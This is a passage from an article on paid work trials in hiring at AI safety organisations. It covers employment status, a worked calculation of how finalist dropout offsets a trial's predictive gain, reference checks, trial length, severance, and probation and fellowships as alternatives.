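Most in-person trials look more like employment on the two main factors, because the organization chooses the project, a supervisor directs it, and the trialist earns a fixed amount however well it goes. Their short length makes them look more like contract work. A freelance researcher who completes a defined project remotely, for a negotiated fee and alongside other clients, would have a stronger claim to be a contractor. Actual practice matters more than the wording of the contract, so an employer can't settle the question by calling the trialist a contractor.

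The federal rule does not override state law, and several of these organizations are in California. California presumes that workers are employees unless the employer can show, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. A research organization would struggle to show this about a trialist doing research, although the state exempts some professional services from the test.

The new rule also doesn't determine how a trialist is taxed. An American employer withholds tax from an employee's wages and pays half of their Social Security and Medicare contributions, while a contractor pays both halves. The same advertised rate can therefore be worth noticeably less to a contractor, who may also have to arrange health insurance if they left a job for the trial.

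## When is a trial worth requiring, and how should it be run?

An employer can learn more about each finalist from a trial and still make a worse hire, because some finalists will drop out rather than do one. A simple calculation shows how few dropouts it takes for the loss to outweigh the gain.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an employer has four equally promising finalists for one job and hires whoever scores highest at the last stage. On average, that person will outperform a finalist picked at random by:

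expected gain = predictive validity × expected highest score

The gain is in standard deviations of job performance. The expected highest score is the average top score when each finalist's score is drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two finalists, 0.85 for three and 1.03 for four. The validities in this table are made up for the example.

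| Last stage | Assumed validity | Finalists who take part | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 0.3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Trial | 0.5 | 4 | 0.51 |
| Trial | 0.5 | 3 | 0.42 |
| Trial | 0.5 | 2 | 0.28 |

The trial is still the better choice if one of the four finalists drops out, but not if two do. With two finalists left, the trial would need a validity of about 0.55 to match interviewing all four.

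The calculation assumes that scores and performance follow a bell curve, that the top scorer accepts the job, and that the validities hold among finalists, who are more alike than applicants in general. It also assumes that the trial replaces the interviews. Nobody has published a validity for trials at AI safety organizations, and 0.5 may be too high.

The most important assumption is that the finalists who drop out are no better than those who stay. The trial with three finalists beats the interviews by 0.11 standard deviations, so its advantage disappears if those three average 0.11 below the original four. In the worst case, the best of the four drops out, and the other three would average 0.34 below the original group and be harder to tell apart. The trial would then do no better than picking one of the original four at random.

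Employers also lose strong candidates who never apply. In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, a question-and-answer thread, a professional with 15 years' experience wrote that a paid seven-hour test had "really diminished" their motivation to apply for a job they were excited about. This is one person's account, but a week-long trial takes several times as long.

An employer can avoid much of this loss by making the trial optional and judging anyone who declines it on interviews and work tests. The employer would have less evidence about finalists who decline, but could still hire any of the four.

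### Trial time per hire

Open Philanthropy's 12 three-month trials led to four hires, or nine months of trial work per hire. EAF's four one-week trials led to two offers, or two weeks per offer, not counting the extended trial it gave a third person. The difference is roughly twentyfold, mostly because Open Philanthropy's trials were longer. Open Philanthropy hired a third of its trialists and EAF made offers to half, so inviting fewer people would have closed only a little of the gap.

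Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, used even less time. According to *Hiring retrospective*, about 145 people applied to be its research communicator and 24 took a two-hour work test. Five then did an 11-hour work trial, and the organization hired one of them. The trials took 55 hours in total, or about seven working days.

These figures leave out the time staff spent supervising, and they don't show who hired better. Nine months could be worth it for someone who does excellent work for many years, but the employer would need reason to think a shorter trial would have missed that person.

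### Whom to invite and what to tell them

80,000 Hours invites people to a trial only if it thinks it is at least 50% likely to offer them the job. Its *Expression of Interest* page for advisers (undated) gives this threshold for a trial of two to five days, and Huon Porteous gave the same threshold in *AMA about roles at 80,000 Hours* (August 2024). If these estimates are accurate, at least half of trialists get offers, so each offer takes on average at most four days of trial work when trials last two days, and at most ten when they last five.

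When there is only one job, at most two finalists can each have a 50% chance of getting it. The four equally promising finalists in the example would each have a 25% chance, so an employer using this threshold wouldn't invite them all at once. It could try them one at a time and hire the first to meet a fixed standard, but those still waiting might take other jobs.

There should arguably be an upper threshold too, because a trial is useful to the employer only if it could change the decision. An employer that is already 95% sure of someone would do better to make an offer. Open Philanthropy did this with the applicant whose work tests were outstanding.

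80,000 Hours mentions the trial on its application page so that people can decide whether they could do it before spending hours on earlier stages. The wording needs care, because an ambiguous phrase in EAF's advertisement implied that a two-hour work test would take four days, even though EAF published a detailed timeline. If the length of a trial is negotiable, the advertisement should make that clear, or people with jobs may rule themselves out.

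### Checking references first

EAF called references during the trial week and was considering calling them earlier. Its staff thought a reference could replace a longer trial if the referee was honest about the candidate's weaknesses. No call determined whether EAF hired someone, but the calls helped staff understand candidates' relative strengths.

Commenters on *Takeaways from EAF's Hiring Round* disagreed about when to check references. One wanted employers to call references when deciding whom to invite to a trial, since a bad reference could save both sides a wasted week. Another strongly advised waiting until the employer had decided to make an offer. This commenter was willing to trouble their referees only a few times, so early requests had put them off applying for jobs.

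Calling referees just before the trial seems a reasonable compromise, since only a few finalists are left. It also lets the employer design trial tasks to test any doubts a referee raises. The employer should accept referees other than the current manager. In EAF's script for the calls, staff end by asking whether they can get in touch again if questions come up during the trial week.

Some employers also ask mutual acquaintances about a candidate. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, written by a hiring manager, describes this as very useful, especially when the acquaintance has worked with both the employer and the candidate. But a commenter there now turns down most such requests, and usually asks the employer to get the candidate's consent first. Some requests had even been about people the commenter was managing at the time. Such a request could reveal someone's job search to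 their boss, so employers should ask for the candidate's consent first.

### Length and place

The right length for a trial depends on what the employer still doesn't know about the candidate. A day on a real task may be enough to see whether an engineer can work in an unfamiliar codebase, but it takes longer to see whether a researcher can choose a good question and drop a bad one.

Starting with a short trial and extending it only in unclear cases saves a lot of time. If four candidates each did a four-week trial, they would work 16 weeks in total. If each did one week and only one of them needed another three, the total would be seven weeks.

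Remote trials are easier for people who can't travel, but they are harder to supervise. EAF allowed one mainly because staff already had a good sense of how the person fitted in with the team, and it arranged video calls with colleagues who knew them less well.

A weekend trial lets candidates keep their annual leave, and an 11-hour trial like Giving What We Can's would fit into a weekend. But candidates may be tired after a full week at their own job, and unless the team also works that weekend, the employer learns little about how they work with others. Weekend trials therefore suit work that people mostly do alone.

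### Criteria and feedback

In March 2019, Muehlhauser thought Open Philanthropy's trial tasks might need several more rounds of testing before staff were happy with them. EAF had a staff member in a similar role take its operations work test first, which was an easy way to catch problems and also gave the graders a benchmark. An employer could do the same with trial tasks.

Linear has a template for a one-week trial. The trialist gets a list of contacts and a dedicated chat channel. The project team explains the task on Monday and gives feedback on Wednesday. The template also tells trialists not to worry if they don't hear much praise, because the team doesn't usually offer immediate reassurance. Other employers could adapt the template, but they should add the criteria that colleagues will use to decide.

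*How to Hire a Team*, a short guide on LessWrong, recommends that employers decide at the start how they will know whether a hire is working out and what they will do if not, and that they tell the hire both. It also suggests judging a candidate's work as if a colleague had produced it, since work that seems good for an interview task may look much worse by that standard. The guide's author has never hired or managed a research team, and a commenter who has hired researchers disagreed with some of the core advice without giving details. Still, Open Philanthropy's trialists were researchers, and they suffered from not knowing how staff would judge them.

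### Ending early and severance

Lightcone argues for quick decisions in *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out*, an essay online by December 2025. The essay is more about who belongs in online communities and shared offices than about Lightcone's own staff, but some of its reasoning applies to trials. People who stay in a position that won't last miss other opportunities and form relationships they will have to break off. Lightcone's main concern is that people who invest heavily in a group and then have to leave can become its worst enemies. This seems far-fetched after a one-week trial, but resentment is a more realistic risk after three months.

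Some commenters doubted that anyone can identify a bad fit early with much confidence. The essay's author replied that it is usually quite obvious. But at Open Philanthropy, staff needed about two months to assess most trialists well. An employer could therefore schedule a review partway through a long trial and end the trial then only if the problem is clear and unlikely to change. It should still pay for the full agreed period, so that the trialist can use the remaining time to look for work.

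Severance matters when candidates have to leave a job for the trial. If all eight of Open Philanthropy's rejected trialists took their three months' severance, the organization paid for 36 months of trial work and 24 months of severance, or 15 months' pay for each of its four hires. On the same terms, an employer that hired half its trialists would pay for nine months per hire. This gives employers a financial reason to invite only people they are likely to hire. A trial of a few days doesn't need severance, because candidates can keep their jobs.

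### Interviews and probation as substitutes

Better interviews may help as much as a trial. In the example, raising interview validity from 0.3 to 0.4 would increase the gain with four finalists to 0.41, almost the same as the gain from a trial that one finalist refuses. EAF was considering redesigning its interviews to test independent thinking and reasoning in real time, which its forms and work tests didn't capture well. Apollo Research's process shows that an AI safety organization can hire this way, although outsiders can't tell how good the results are.

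An employer can also make a firm offer after the interviews and use probation to check its decision. *From job posting to hire* describes a four-step hiring round at an organization that raises money for effective charities. The steps took finalists about six hours, and the organization then gave new staff permanent contracts with a probation period. The round took about 160 hours of staff time, compared with 400 for EAF's, though the jobs were different.

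Candidates who would have to resign either way should nearly always prefer three months of probation to a three-month trial. The drawback for employers is that they can't compare finalists, since they see only the person they chose, and they must be willing to dismiss that person. A commenter on *How to Hire a Team* called their first hire a terrible mistake, made worse only by spending too long trying to fix it. A fixed review date would make it harder to put off the decision.

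### Fellowships as a substitute

As of November 2026, Redwood Research's careers page directs people who want a fellowship to MATS and Astra, though it doesn't present either as a route to a staff job. MATS's page on its Redwood stream lists 11 Redwood mentors, and the biographies of four (Aryan Bhatt, Cody Rushing, Tyler Tracy and Vivek Hebbar) mention that they attended MATS themselves. The biographies don't state whether Redwood staff mentored them there, so Redwood may have hired some of them without seeing their work first-hand.

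The programmes' own figures are less specific. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* page reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at organizations including Redwood and METR. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports about 80% for MATS alumni. Neither organization says how many fellows got jobs with their own mentors. Many of these people might have entered the field anyway, since they were already keen enough to apply.

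*Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* describes an eight-week programme for 2026 run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. One of the programme's stated main goals is to find full-time hires. Fellows choose a project in the first week and work on it for the other seven. For someone who wants a job at MIRI, the fellowship is much like an extended trial.

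Fellowships have some advantages over trials for people who aren't hired at the end. Fellows may leave with a published paper and a mentor who can recommend them to other employers, so several organizations can benefit from one period of observation. Fellowships can also help some foreigners who couldn't accept pay for a trial, since Astra supports certain exchange and student visas.

But fellowships take even more time than most trials. The main MATS programme lasts 12 weeks, and fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. Astra's current programme is full-time from September 2026 to February 2027. Astra applicants also go through the usual screening, as they have to provide at least two references and pass a coding test, work tests and an interview.

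The pay is also low for experienced staff. MIRI's stipend is $1,200 for a 40-hour week, or about $62,000 a year, and Astra's is $8,400 a month, or about $101,000 a year. FAR.AI advertised a salary of at least $170,000 for its research lead. A fellowship may suit a recent graduate who needs research experience, but a senior engineer would usually find it easier to take a week's leave for a trial.
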